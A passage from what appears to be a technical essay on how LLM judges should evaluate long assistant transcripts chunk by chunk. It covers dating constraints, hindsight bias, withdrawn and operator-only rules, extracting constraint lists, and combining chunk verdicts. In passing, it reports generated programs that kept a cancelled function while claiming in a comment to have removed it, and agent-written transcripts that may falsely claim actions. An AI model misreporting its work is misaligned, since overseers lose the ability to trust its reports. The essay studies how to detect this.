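If nobody ends a constraint c, end(c) is infinite. Rules in the system prompt start at turn 0. The assistant breaches a constraint at turn t if what it does in that turn conflicts with any constraint in force at that turn.

The two inequality signs differ because each turn opens with the user's message. The request for vegetarian restaurants comes before the assistant's reply in turn 25, so the rule covers that reply. For the same reason, the old price cap no longer covers the assistant's reply in turn 42. The $200 cap applies from turn 1 to turn 41 and the $260 cap from turn 42 onwards, so exactly one cap applies at every turn. Agents that work for an hour between user messages may need something more precise than turn numbers, such as message numbers, because a user can interrupt them partway through.

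### A benchmark whose constraints never end

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLEXIF*, date constraints in a similar way. They test whether models can satisfy several constraints that arrive at different points in a conversation of up to ten user turns. Each constraint carries the number of the turn that states it, with 0 for the system prompt, and stays in force for the rest of the conversation. The researchers score only the model's final response r to the conversation x, which has to satisfy all k constraints:

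pass(x, r) = v₁(x, r) × v₂(x, r) × … × v_k(x, r).

Each v is 1 if the response satisfies that constraint and 0 if it doesn't.

This works for the benchmark because every constraint has begun by the last turn. In the half of the benchmark that programs check, the simulated user's other requests are only about content, so they can't contradict an earlier constraint, and a judge could apply one undated list without making a mistake. But the design leaves out constraints that the user withdraws or replaces, as well as the assistant's earlier turns, some of which come before a constraint begins. In the travel conversation, this design would keep the $200 cap in force until turn 60, alongside the $260 cap, and fail the hotel booked at turn 55. Xu and colleagues note that another benchmark, EvolIF, changes constraints during the conversation and scores every turn.

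Even when constraints never changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models, satisfied all of them in only 48.4% of the program-checked tasks. Models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones, so an evaluator has no reason to repeat only the oldest rules in every chunk. The number of constraints mattered much more. With three constraints, most models' pass rates were about a third of what they were with one. A constraint's age may matter more in the travel assistant's conversation, which is six times as long as the longest of these, but a user who keeps adding rules will probably see more of them broken.

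### Four bookings and four pinned blocks

Four bookings in the travel conversation test the pinned block. The table assumes a judge that applies exactly the rules it can see, either in the block or in its own chunk. "Original instructions" means the system prompt and the user's first request, which include the $200 cap. "Final list" means the rules in force at turn 60, which are a $260 cap and vegetarian restaurants only.

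| Booking | Correct verdict | Nothing pinned | Original instructions | Final list, no dates | Dated list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steakhouse, turn 8 | Permitted | Passes | Passes | False alarm | Passes |
| Steakhouse, turn 33 | Breach | Missed violation | Missed violation | Flags | Flags |
| $240 hotel, turn 37 | Breach | Missed violation | Flags | Missed violation | Flags |
| $240 hotel, turn 55 | Permitted | Passes | False alarm | Passes | Passes |

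When nothing is pinned, the judge of chunk 1 sees the $200 cap in turn 1 but no rule about restaurants, so it correctly passes the first steakhouse. Chunk 4 contains no constraint from the user, so its judge passes both breaches. The judge of chunk 6 correctly passes the second hotel, but it would also have passed a hotel that cost $900.

The original instructions give every judge the $200 cap. Both steakhouses pass because the block has no restaurant rule. The judge correctly flags the hotel at turn 37, but it also flags the hotel at turn 55 because the block still has the old cap.

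With the final list of constraints, the judge of chunk 4 correctly flags the second steakhouse and the judge of chunk 6 correctly passes the second hotel. But the judge of chunk 1 wrongly flags the first steakhouse under a rule that the user stated 17 turns later, and the judge of chunk 4 wrongly passes the first hotel under a cap that the user set five turns later.

The dated list has three lines: a $200 cap for turns 1 to 41, a $260 cap from turn 42 on, and a rule from turn 25 on that restaurants must be vegetarian. The restaurant rule applies to turn 33 but not to turn 8. The hotel at turn 37 is subject to the $200 cap, and the hotel at turn 55 is subject to the $260 cap.

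With each of the other three blocks, the judge gets two bookings right, so all three would have the same accuracy score. The errors depend on the direction of the change. When a user adds or tightens a rule, a judge given the original instructions misses later breaches, and one given the final list raises false alarms about earlier conduct. When a user relaxes or withdraws a rule, a judge given the original instructions raises false alarms about later conduct, and one given the final list misses earlier breaches.

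Neither the original instructions nor the final list is safer in general. In this conversation, the original instructions are wrong about meat restaurants for 36 turns and the final list for 24. For hotels between $200 and $260, the original instructions are wrong for 19 turns and the final list for 41. With a list that records when each constraint starts but not when it ends, as in ComplexIF, a judge would assess three of the four bookings correctly and raise a false alarm at turn 55.

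### Whether a judge can ignore what came later

A real judge may not apply a dated list so exactly. If the judge of chunk 1 reads that the user wants vegetarian restaurants from turn 25 onward, it has to ignore this when it reaches the steakhouse at turn 8. People are bad at this. Once they know how something turned out, they tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

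The evaluator can label later constraints or withhold them. The first option is to give every judge the full list with dates and instructions to apply each rule only from its start. The evaluator can instead remove from each judge's list any rule that starts after that judge's chunk ends, much as Counsel hid later steps from its judges.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested whether telling a model to ignore an outcome works. The main test used 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In separate calls, a model estimated how likely an outcome was, first without knowing what had happened and then after learning that it had happened. Only some of the prompts that disclosed the outcome told the model to set it aside and judge "from the situation alone".

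With the instruction, knowing the outcome did not raise estimates in any of the four configurations that Jhang tested for this (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash). The estimates were slightly lower than those made without the outcome, and the study doesn't identify why. Leaving the instruction out raised them by 3.93 percentage points for Sonnet and 0.85 for Gemini at its high setting. Both effects are below five points, which Jhang set in advance as the smallest difference of interest. On this evidence, a plain instruction is worth including, though current models may not need it much.

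*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports a less reassuring result from a different task. A model wrote a lesson after reading about an agent that had sensibly chosen the more reliable of two tools but failed by chance. A new session of the same model then read the lesson before choosing a tool for the next run. Averaged over 11 models, the new session picked the less reliable tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead. Adding an instruction for the lesson writer to consider whether the decision was sound "given only what was known before the outcome" reduced the rate only to 7.5%.

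The models varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading a lesson from a chance failure, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time. The study measured how a lesson affects a later choice, and none of its models had to decide whether someone had broken a rule.

Two other studies used tasks closer to judging. According to both Jhang and Nakayashiki, Matsuura and colleagues (2026) found in *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* that models shifted their judgments in a way consistent with hindsight when they saw complete patient timelines. Nakayashiki also cites Almeida and colleagues (2024), who repeated an experiment on legal responsibility and found much larger hindsight effects in language models than in people. Deciding whether someone was to blame is much like judging a chunk, but the models in that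 study are now old.

Researchers who test forecasting have a harder version of the problem, because they can't delete what a model learned in training the way an evaluator can delete a line from a list of constraints. They often ask models about events that have already happened and tell them to use only what was known before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this with nine models and 470 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and found that the models failed to simulate ignorance. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) likewise found "no prompt-only shortcut to eliminating look-ahead bias", meaning the use of information from after the specified date.

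Some evaluators combine the two methods. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, had a model judge the decisions that medical AI systems made at successive points in 300 patient cases. The judge knew each patient's final diagnosis, because it could reveal risks that were easy to overlook at the time. The researchers withheld all test results and other evidence that arrived after the decision. Their prompt also set four rules against hindsight:

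- Judge each decision on the evidence available when the system made it.
- Accept any alternative that a clinician could defend.
- Don't penalise a system for missing the final diagnosis before the evidence supported it.
- Rate harm as moderate or severe only if the decision could credibly have hurt this patient, and not just because it didn't fit the diagnosis.

The judge still rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians who provided the reference ratings. The gap shows that the judge was too severe, but it doesn't show why. The clinicians also knew the final diagnosis, so hindsight by itself doesn't explain the difference.

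Nobody seems to have compared labelling later constraints with their turn numbers and withholding them from judges of transcripts. A dated rule is probably easier to handle than a known outcome, since the judge only has to see that turn 8 comes before turn 25. The risk of hindsight is greater with vaguer criteria. A judge asked whether the assistant was attentive to the user's needs at turn 8 might think the assistant should have asked about diet before booking a steakhouse. A judge who didn't know what the user said later would be unlikely to think of this.

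Withholding constraints that aren't in force during a chunk takes little enough work to be the default. Chunk 1's judge would get only the $200 cap, chunk 4's would also get the restaurant rule, and chunk 6's would get the restaurant rule and the $260 cap, with no mention of the $200 cap. The evaluator can put this short list in the reminder after the chunk, which leaves the cached block before it unchanged.

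When a rule changes within a chunk, the judge still needs to know which turns each version covers. In chunk 5, the old cap applies to turn 41 and the new one to turns 42 to 50, so the judge needs both. Alternatively, the evaluator can start a new chunk at each change. Chunks covering turns 1–10, 11–20, 21–24, 25–34, 35–41, 42–51 and 52–60 would each have one fixed set of constraints. This takes seven calls instead of six and adds 5,000 input tokens, which with caching on Claude Opus 5.5 cost as much as 250 uncached ones. It would be impractical if the user changed a constraint every other turn.

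*Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* recommends turning on reasoning and making the model justify that each fact could have been known on the date in question, which is useful advice when a judge has to see dates. A chunk judge could write down the turn in which the booking was made and the turns in which the rule applied before giving its verdict.

An evaluator could test a particular judge by borrowing the design of *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). In one experiment, a user describes a dispute and asks whose side the model takes. Some prompts tell the model to ignore which party is the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. Another version replaces the parties with letters, so the prompt doesn't reveal which one is the user. The equivalent for a transcript judge is to run chunk 1 without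 the restaurant rule, with the rule dated, and with the dated rule plus an instruction to ignore it until it starts.

### Rules that reach backwards

Users sometimes state a rule that seems to apply to things the assistant has already done. Suppose that at turn 12 the assistant books a room that costs $190, or $215 with taxes, and at turn 28 the user writes that the $200 cap was supposed to include taxes. Whether turn 12 was a breach depends on the original wording. If the user had asked for "$200 all in", they are only repeating the rule at turn 28. If the user had written "$200 a night", the assistant could defend either reading, and the stricter one applies from turn 28.

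A judge who has read turn 28 will find the stricter reading more obvious than it was at the time. The answer depends on how a careful reader would have understood the words then, so the evaluator should put the question to a judge who sees only the conversation up to turn 12.

A user can also give permission after the fact. If the user writes at turn 39 that the $240 hotel booked at turn 37 is fine after all, the assistant still ignored the price cap when it booked. An evaluation of the assistant's conduct should count the breach, perhaps with a note that the user accepted the result. If the assistant had given the price first and the user had agreed to it, there would be no breach, because the exception would have applied before the booking.

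A new rule can also require the assistant to fix earlier work. Suppose that at turn 25 the user adds, "Please change any bookings that don't fit." The assistant was still allowed to book the steakhouse at turn 8, but from turn 25 it has to replace that booking. This duty ends when the assistant replaces the booking or the user drops the request. The assistant breaches it by leaving the booking in place for too long, so the judge needs a deadline, such as the end of the conversation or the next time the assistant works on restaurants.

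The judge of chunk 3 also needs a fact from outside the chunk. It can read the user's request but can't tell that there is a steakhouse booking to replace. A list of constraints doesn't include earlier bookings, so the evaluator has to add a record of them.

In the hospital cases Chen and colleagues studied, the failure clinicians recorded most often was leaving out an urgent action. The researchers scored omissions within a set window of time, so they didn't fault a system for something it still had time to do.

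Repairs can also cause new problems. Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback in 150 cases where a system had made an error. Telling the system what was wrong, what to do instead and why resolved 73.6% of the errors, while a bare request to reconsider resolved 24.8%. But a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem appeared within the next two decision points in 30.2% of cases after the detailed correction and 19.7% after the bare request. A judge should therefore check both that the assistant replaced the steakhouse and that the replacement meets the constraints in force when it was booked.

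Users often don't say whether a new rule covers existing bookings. If a user asks for vegetarian restaurants when the steakhouse dinner is still to come, a good assistant would mention the dinner and ask whether to change it. It's less clear that failing to mention it is a breach. The evaluator should settle this in the rubric, because otherwise six judges may well decide it differently.

### Changes the user has no authority to make

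The formula for when a constraint is in force is correct only if whoever ends the constraint is entitled to end it. Suppose the system prompt requires the assistant to read the total price back before paying, and at turn 30 the user says to stop doing that. If the operator hasn't allowed users to turn the rule off, it stays in force, and the assistant breaches it by paying at turn 37 without reading the total back.

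If the list always followed the user's latest message, it would end the rule at turn 30. The judge would then miss the breach, and might wrongly flag the assistant if it kept reading prices back as the operator required. Each entry should therefore state who set the constraint and whether the user may change it. A failed attempt to change a constraint can stay in the list with a note that it had no effect. Otherwise, a judge whose chunk contains turn 30 may assume the user's message changed the rule.

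Two limits on the same thing needn't conflict. If the operator caps hotels at $250 and the user raises their own cap to $260, both caps apply, so the assistant must stay within the lower one. The $240 hotel at turn 55 is still allowed, but a $255 hotel would break the operator's rule even though it is within the user's cap. If the operator's cap were $225, the booking at turn 55 would break it too, and a judge given only the user's constraints would pass it.

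Most users can add restrictions more freely than they can remove them. For example, the operator of a travel service is unlikely to object to a request for vegetarian restaurants. But some requests that sound like restrictions, such as the one about price read-backs, would stop the assistant from doing something the operator requires. A rule that users may only tighten constraints therefore doesn't settle every case.

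### Requirements the assistant hasn't heard or no longer has

In tests with simulated users, the pinned task may contain requirements that the user hasn't revealed yet, as in VitaBench. If the travel conversation used a simulated user, the user's instructions might include a vegetarian diet from the start, even though the user doesn't mention it until turn 25. Every judge would then see the restaurant rule without knowing when it was introduced, and the judge of chunk 1 would flag the steakhouse at turn 8.

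A constraint takes effect when the user tells the assistant about it, regardless of what the simulator's instruction contains. For verdicts on individual turns, it is safer to take constraints from the user's messages and not show the judge the simulator's instruction. The instruction is still useful at the end of the run for checking whether the user got everything they wanted.

If the simulated user never mentions the diet, the dietary rule never takes effect, and no restaurant booking can break it. The run may still fail a test of whether the user was satisfied, possibly because the simulator omitted part of its script or because the assistant should have asked. An evaluator who expects the assistant to ask about dietary needs before booking can make that a separate rubric item that applies from the first turn.

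The opposite problem occurs when the assistant receives a constraint but later loses it because software replaces the early part of the conversation with a summary. Suppose a summary made at turn 30 leaves out the $200 cap. When the assistant books the $240 hotel at turn 37, the cap is no longer in its context.

The booking is still a breach, because the user set the cap, never withdrew it, and probably doesn't know that a summary exists. But the fault lies with whatever wrote the summary, not with the decision at turn 37. The summary may have been written by the same model in an earlier call or by a separate component that the developer chose.

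The evaluator can separate the two by asking whether the constraint was in force and whether it was in the assistant's context when the assistant acted. An operator deciding whether to release the assistant should count every breach, since the customer pays for the hotel either way. A researcher comparing how well models follow instructions may want to count only breaches where the rule was in the model's context. Under Counsel's standard, the judge sees what the agent had, so it would pass the booking at turn 37 and the operator would not see the problem.

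To find the cause, the evaluator can give a judge each summary and the constraints in force at turn 30, and ask which constraints the summary preserves. This takes one short call per summary. The earliest constraints need the most careful check.

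## Keeping a dated list of constraints for the judge

A judge that applies a dated list correctly gets all four travel bookings right, but transcripts don't come with such a list. The evaluator has to build one before judging starts, and with thousands of transcripts, a language model will have to do most of that work.

### Building the list

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the system prompt and the user's messages in order, and label each one with its turn number.
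2. Have a model read them from beginning to end. Whenever a message adds, amends or withdraws a constraint, the model records the change, the turn, who made it and their exact words.
3. Have a program work out from these records when each constraint starts and ends.
4. For each chunk, have the program select the constraints in force at the start, along with any change inside the chunk and its turn.

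With start and end turns defined as in the previous section, the list for a chunk covering turns a to b contains every constraint c for which

start(c) ≤ b and end(c) > a.

The model's input should also include the assistant's message just before each user message, because users often answer a question instead of stating a rule. If the assistant asks whether it may look at hotels up to $260 and the user replies "Yes, fine", the reply changes the cap without mentioning a number. The record should then quote both messages. This pass can leave out tool results, since a hotel's website can't change the user's budget.

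Suppose the travel assistant's system prompt includes the rule about reading back the total price, and the messages have the wording below. The first pass would produce four records:

| Record | Operation | Turn | Source | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add | 0 | System prompt | "Read the total price back to the user before paying." |
| 2 | Add | 1 | User | "Hotels should be $200 a night at most." |
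| 3 | Add | 25 | User | "Only vegetarian restaurants from now on, please." |
| 4 | Amend record 2 | 42 | User | "You can go up to $260 a night for the hotel." |

The program would turn these into the following lists for the last three chunks:

| Chunk | In force at the start | Changes inside the chunk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (turns 31–40) | Read back the total before paying (system prompt); hotels at most $200 a night (user, turn 1); vegetarian restaurants only (user, turn 25) | None |
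| 5 (turns 41–50) | Read back the total before paying (system prompt); hotels at most $200 a night (user, turn 1); vegetarian restaurants only (user, turn 25) | From turn 42, hotels at most $260 a night (user) |
| 6 (turns 51–60) | Read back the total before paying (system prompt); vegetarian restaurants only (user, turn 25); hotels at most $260 a night (user, turn 42) | None |

Each entry should also include the quotation. Even so, the lists are short and add little to the reminder after each chunk.

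A program can also check the judge's findings against the constraints in force at each turn. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly in a benchmark of conversations where the user's requirements develop over time. A language model extracts evidence from the assistant's final response, and fixed rules decide whether the response passes. For the travel assistant, the judge of chunk 4 would report a $240 hotel booked at turn 37, and the program would look up the price cap for that turn. This works for prices and dates, but the judge would still have to decide whether a restaurant counts as vegetarian.

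### A formal version

Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, trained small models to keep track of requirements that users add, change and withdraw. They describe the constraints after turn t as

S_t = (A_t, R_t),

where A_t is the set of active constraints and R_t is the set of constraints that the user has withdrawn or replaced, which they call tombstones. Three operations change these sets:

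- ADD(c) puts c into A.
- AMEND(c → c′) puts the new version, c′, into A and moves the old one, c, to R.
- REVOKE(c) moves c from A to R.

If the user restates a withdrawn constraint, it becomes active again. For the travel user's own constraints, A_41 contains the $200 cap and the restaurant rule, and R_41 is empty. After turn 42, A contains the $260 cap and the restaurant rule, and R contains the $200 cap.

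This scheme needs some changes for judging. A judge reviews past turns and needs the state at each of them, whereas a model writing the next reply needs only the current state. Storing each operation with its turn number provides this. If the user drops the restaurant rule at turn 45 and restores it at turn 52, the list needs a separate entry for each period when the rule applied. A_t also holds at most one constraint of each kind, so a new price cap replaces the old one. That would be wrong if the operator and the user had each set a cap, so the program should allow one constraint of each kind per source.

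### Whether models can write the list

Varshney and Yadav first asked an untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B, to write out its own constraint state before every reply. In 240 conversations, the written state matched the true state in 0.3% of turns. The model left constraints out, confused one kind with another, invented constraints from the content of the task, and always left the list of withdrawn constraints empty. Its replies also got worse, with the share of active constraints it followed falling from 79.3% to 58.7% and the share of withdrawn constraints it still followed rising from 10.9% to 16.2%.

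This is a very poor result, but it probably understates how well an evaluator could do. The test counted a state as wrong if it had even one error, and the model had to write the list and answer the user in the same response. An evaluator can use a much stronger model and have it write only the list.

Training improved the lists a great deal, but only for familiar rules. After the first stage of training, the model's list was exactly right in 98.1% of turns when the conversations contained only kinds of rule it had trained on, but in only 52.7% when they also included new kinds. Similarly, an extraction prompt tested on travel bookings may work less well on medical advice.

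A correct list also didn't guarantee that the model used it. After a second stage of training, the model wrote the correct list in about 92% of turns with familiar rules, yet it followed 25.8% of withdrawn rules, compared with 11.0% before any training. A final stage trained it to prefer responses that didn't follow withdrawn rules. This reduced the figure to 4.2%, while the accuracy of the lists hardly changed. If judges have the same weakness, testing the list alone won't reveal it. An evaluator should also give the judge a human-verified list and check whether its verdicts are right.

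### Whether to mention withdrawn rules

Varshney and Yadav also gave the untrained model a correct list, which a program wrote and placed before every user message. They tested two versions in 300 conversations that included the new kinds of rule:

| What the model received | Withdrawn rules still followed | Active rules honoured |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13.0% | 79.9% |
| Conversation and active rules | 14.8% | 87.7% |
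| Conversation, active rules, and withdrawn rules marked "do not follow" | 38.0% | 87.1% |

Both lists helped the model follow active rules. But naming the withdrawn rules nearly tripled how often the model followed them, even though the list included an instruction not to.

Zhu (2026), in *Dead text or binding clause?*, got a different result with a system called ReBIND, which keeps a similar record of constraints for coding tasks. In the main tests, a user asks for a program and five extra helper functions, then cancels one of them. The model, Qwen3-8B, receives all the user's messages at once and writes a single program. It therefore has to work out which requirements still apply, as a judge would if it were given the raw messages. Zhu measured how often the program still contained the cancelled function:

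| What the model received | Cancelled function still present |
|---|---|
| The user's messages | 13.5% |
| The messages and an irrelevant note | 14.0% |
| The messages and a note that the user had cancelled the requirement | 8.7% |
| The messages and a note on what to do instead | 4.7% |
| Only a list of the requirements in force | 0 of 378 programs |

In Zhu's study, a reminder that named the cancelled requirement helped. Differences between the studies might explain this. Zhu added one sentence about one requirement, while Varshney and Yadav repeated a whole list of formatting rules, such as avoiding commas, before every message. Neither study tested which difference mattered.

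ReBIND's last version worked best, probably because the cancelled requirement was never in the model's input. With Varshney and Yadav's list of active rules, the old request stayed in the conversation, and the model followed withdrawn rules about as often as before. The judge of chunk 6 would be closer to the ReBIND case, since the $200 cap appears in neither its chunk nor its list. In Zhu's tests, however, 6.0% of the answers produced from the compiled list could not be parsed as code, compared with 0.2% for the original messages, and the average score for meeting the requirements fell by 0.034.

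The problem also depended on the number of requirements and the strength of the model. When other messages came between the requirement and its cancellation, the cancelled function appeared in 1.1% of Qwen3-8B's programs with two helper functions, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. Two stronger models, Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2.7-Code, never included it in about 600 programs each.

All these experiments tested models writing replies, and the failures came from small models. A judge might also enforce a withdrawn rule because its prompt mentions it, but this is only a hypothesis, and a strong judge might never do so. The possibility is still another reason to leave out rules that ended before the chunk began. When a rule changes inside the chunk, the results from ReBIND suggest stating the new version positively, as in "From turn 42, hotels at most $260 a night", rather than writing "ignore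 the $200 cap".

Some of the programs in Zhu's study contained the cancelled function and a comment saying the model had removed it. In a blind review, a human annotator missed four such cases. A judge should likewise check what the assistant booked, even if the assistant says it has respected the new budget.

### Constraints that accumulate

Users who keep adding rules make the list more necessary. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested 11 models in simulated conversations of 50 turns, with constraints taken from real chats. They counted a turn as successful if the response satisfied every active constraint. The table gives the average fall in success between the first turn and the last:

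| How constraints arrived | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One at the start | 26 |
| Three at the start | 38 |
| One, replaced every 10 turns | 23 |
| One, then two more at intervals of 10 turns | 65 |

The last figure looks worse than it is because it compares a first turn with one constraint to a final turn with three. But with all three in force, models that had received them one at a time did worse than models that had received them together. When a constraint was replaced, success returned to its initial level but often fell faster afterwards. When rules accumulate in a conversation, the late chunks are therefore likely to contain the most breaches, and the judges of those chunks depend most on the list.

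SEQUOR's judge reads one response and one active constraint per call, so it never has to work out which rules apply. Judging the travel conversation this way would take 156 calls: 60 for the read-back rule, 60 for whichever price cap was in force, and 36 for the restaurant rule. The judge would also miss anything that spans two turns, such as a price the assistant read back in one turn and charged in the next.

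Canaverde and colleagues tested the judge, GPT-OSS-120B, on answers that other models had written to satisfy or violate a constraint. It correctly identified 98.8% of the violations but only 88.3% of the compliant answers. The researchers inspected only some of these answers, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been real violations. At that error rate, if errors were independent across constraints, the judge would fail a response that satisfied three constraints about 31% of the time, compared with about 12% for one constraint. Some of the 65-point fall could therefore come from the judge's errors.

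### How extraction goes wrong

Mistakes in the list affect every chunk in which the wrong entry applies:

| Mistake | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed addition | The model overlooks the restaurant rule at turn 25 | The judges of chunks 4 to 6 can't enforce it, and the second steakhouse passes |
| Missed amendment | The model overlooks the new cap at turn 42 | The judge of chunk 6 flags the $240 hotel at turn 55 |
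| Invented constraint | The user mentions at turn 3 that they paid $150 a night last year, and the model records a $150 cap | Every later judge flags hotels above $150 |
| Changed meaning | "Only vegetarian restaurants" becomes "restaurants with vegetarian options" | A steakhouse with one meatless dish passes |

Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict won't correct these errors, because every run uses the same list.

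Paraphrasing a constraint can easily change its meaning, as the worked example in SEQUOR's extraction prompt shows. A user writing to their boss about having too many meetings asks for suggestions in a bullet-point list. The example records the constraint as "Write a bullet-point list", without saying that it applies only to the suggestions. A judge enforcing that entry could fail a good email for having ordinary paragraphs. This was harmless for Canaverde and colleagues, who wanted general constraints to reuse in other conversations. Their prompt is still a useful starting point because it records the turn of each constraint, but an evaluator would need to add the user's exact words and a way to record changes.

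The researchers also left out constraints on content, partly because they found these harder to extract than rules about style or format. The travel user's price cap and restaurant rule are both constraints on content.

Withdrawals can be hard to record too. In some of SEQUOR's conversations, the user says "Forget all constraints provided earlier" and gives a new one. The model then has to record a separate withdrawal for each of the user's active constraints and leave the operator's rules in place.

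Extraction errors can carry over into verdicts. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (2026) describes a method for finding inconsistencies in task-oriented dialogues, such as conversations about booking a hotel. The method was 91.6% accurate with the dataset's own annotations and 75.9% accurate when GPT-4o extracted the information, in which case imperfect extraction caused most of the errors. GPT-4o is an old model, and checking consistency is a different task from checking compliance, so the gap could be smaller for a current judge.

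*Neither Over- nor Under-Constrained* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) studies similar errors in evaluators that extract constraints from a user's profile. Unnecessary constraints made the evaluators reject good responses, and missing ones made them accept bad responses. The paper's remedy is to test the list of constraints with counterexamples. A model writes a response that breaks just one constraint, and if a checker finds the response acceptable, that constraint is removed. The model then writes a response that satisfies the whole list but ignores what the user wants, and if the checker rejects it, a new constraint is added.

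On one benchmark, the average of the wrong-rejection and wrong-acceptance rates was 21%, compared with 25% for the best other method. The improvement came entirely from fewer wrong rejections (13% instead of 26%), while wrong acceptances were slightly more common (29% instead of 25%). For a compliance judge, it would be safer to use counterexamples to mark entries for human review than to delete them automatically, because users are entitled to arbitrary rules and a model might rate breaking one as quite acceptable.

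### Checking the list

A program can do the first checks. It can confirm that each quotation appears word for word in the message from the stated turn, which catches fabricated quotations and wrong turn numbers. It can also check that every amendment or withdrawal refers to an earlier constraint, that no constraint ends before it starts, and that the user hasn't ended a rule that only the operator may change. These checks wouldn't catch the invented $150 cap, because the user did mention that price. The judge or a reviewer has to read the quotation and notice that it isn't a request.

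Quotations can't reveal a constraint that the model missed altogether, but the chunk judges might catch it. Every user message falls within a chunk, so the evaluator can ask each judge to report any new, changed or withdrawn constraint that isn't in its list. If the model missed the restaurant rule at turn 25, the judge of chunk 3 might still notice it. The evaluator could then add the rule and rerun chunks 3 to 6.

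A second model can also review the list, but it shouldn't replace people. *TRUEBench* (2025), a benchmark of workplace tasks, compared an automatic reviewer, OpenAI's o3, with human revisions. The model had to identify which sets of constraints needed changes, and its best F1 score was 0.610 out of 1. Automatic checks also left errors in TurnFlow's test scenarios, which models had written. When people reviewed 100 of the scenarios that had passed those checks, 13 failed at least one of three criteria, such as whether the pass-or-fail conditions were valid.

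If the travel user's messages average 40 words, a person could read all 60 in about ten minutes. Doing this for 10,000 conversations would take nearly 1,700 hours, so the evaluator would have to review a sample. If a random sample of n lists contains no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, the approximate upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. With no errors in a sample of 100, up to about 300 of the 10,000 lists could still be faulty.

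The evaluator should review a second sample of conversations with several changes, since a random sample may contain few of them. High agreement can mean little when almost every case is the same. *Models Recall What They Violate* (Kruthof, 2026) reports 95.1% agreement on constraints that limit a count, but a Cohen's kappa of only 0.04. For human validation, Kruthof selected 110 runs across different models and test conditions and used blinded sets. Reviewers of constraint lists should likewise write their own list from the transcript before they see the model's, because a plausible list makes it harder to notice what is missing.

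## Combining chunk verdicts on rules that span the whole transcript

Suppose the travel user had also said at turn 1 that the whole trip must cost no more than $2,000, and the evaluator repeats this limit in every chunk. The assistant then spends $620 on flights in chunk 2, $180 on trains in chunk 3, $720 on the first hotel in chunk 4, $90 on museum passes in chunk 5 and $480 on the second hotel in chunk 6. The total is $2,090, but no single chunk contains more than $720 of spending, so all six judges would report that the assistant had kept to the budget even if they applied the rule carefully.

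The combining rule, which turns the chunk verdicts into one verdict on the transcript, can't check a total budget from six answers of "within budget", because they contain no amounts to add up. The evaluator has to decide how to settle a rule before asking the chunk judges about it.

### What settles each kind of rule

| Kind of rule | Example | What each chunk judge reports | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|
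| Prohibition | No hotel above the price cap | Any breach in the chunk | Fail if any chunk has a breach |
| Goal | Send the user an itinerary | Whether it happened in the chunk | Pass if any chunk has a success |
| Total | Whole trip at most $2,000 | Each payment and refund | Add them up, then compare with the limit |
| Ordered duty | Read the total back before paying | The turn and amount of each read-back and payment | Match each payment with an earlier read-back |
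| Final state | One hotel for each night at the end | Each booking, change and cancellation | Apply them in order, then check the result |

Verdicts on prohibitions and goals are easy to combine, because a single violation fails a prohibition and a single success meets a goal. The $240 hotel at turn 37 fails the transcript on the price cap regardless of the other five chunks. An itinerary sent in chunk 6 meets the goal of sending one, even though the other five chunks contain none.

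To check a total, the judge only has to find the amounts, and a program can do the arithmetic. If the chunks overlap, the program also needs booking numbers so that it doesn't count a purchase twice. The evaluator should decide whether the limit applies throughout or only at the end. If the assistant cancelled the trains for a full refund after booking the second hotel, the trip would cost $1,910, but the total would have been $2,090 until the refund. Most users wouldn't mind, but a user with a $2,000 card limit might.

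Rules that involve sums also need different tools from rules about order. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, notes that a common logic for rules about past events cannot add numbers. That logic can express "no silent failure in crisis mode", but a limit on the rate of false positives over a period needs a language that supports calculation.

Separate verdicts go wrong most easily on rules that require one action before another. Suppose the assistant reads back the total for the museum passes at turn 40 and pays at turn 41. If chunk 5 contains the payment but not the read-back, its judge may flag a violation even though the assistant did what the operator required. Overlapping chunks would help, but not if the read-back had come at turn 32. If each judge instead lists the read-backs and payments it finds, a program can check whether each payment follows a read-back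 of the same booking at the same price. The program should check the price because a fare can change between the two steps.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a program that checks rules like these against an agent's recorded tool calls, including rules about the order and number of calls. The paper tested seven models on 12 kinds of workflow, and every model did worst on the overall order of the calls. Rules about order are therefore worth checking, even though they are awkward to split across chunks. A program can find a payment in the tool calls by itself, but it would still need a judge to recognise a read-back in conversation.

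The evaluator may be able to check a final state without the transcript. *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software, compared two ways of grading the same 120 runs against human verdicts. A program that inspected the application afterwards agreed with the human verdict on 113 runs, and a language-model judge that read the record agreed on 95. For the travel assistant, the evaluator could look up which bookings exist, which is also safer than trusting the assistant's claim that it cancelled one. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) gives a reason to doubt transcripts, which is that the agent under audit writes part of them.

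### When the assistant undoes something

*VitaBench* gives two different rules for satisfied items. Under the rule in the paper's main text, a satisfied item stays satisfied, while the prompt lets the judge reverse it if the assistant undoes the work. The choice between the rules depends on whether the item is a goal or a final state, and the two are easy to confuse.

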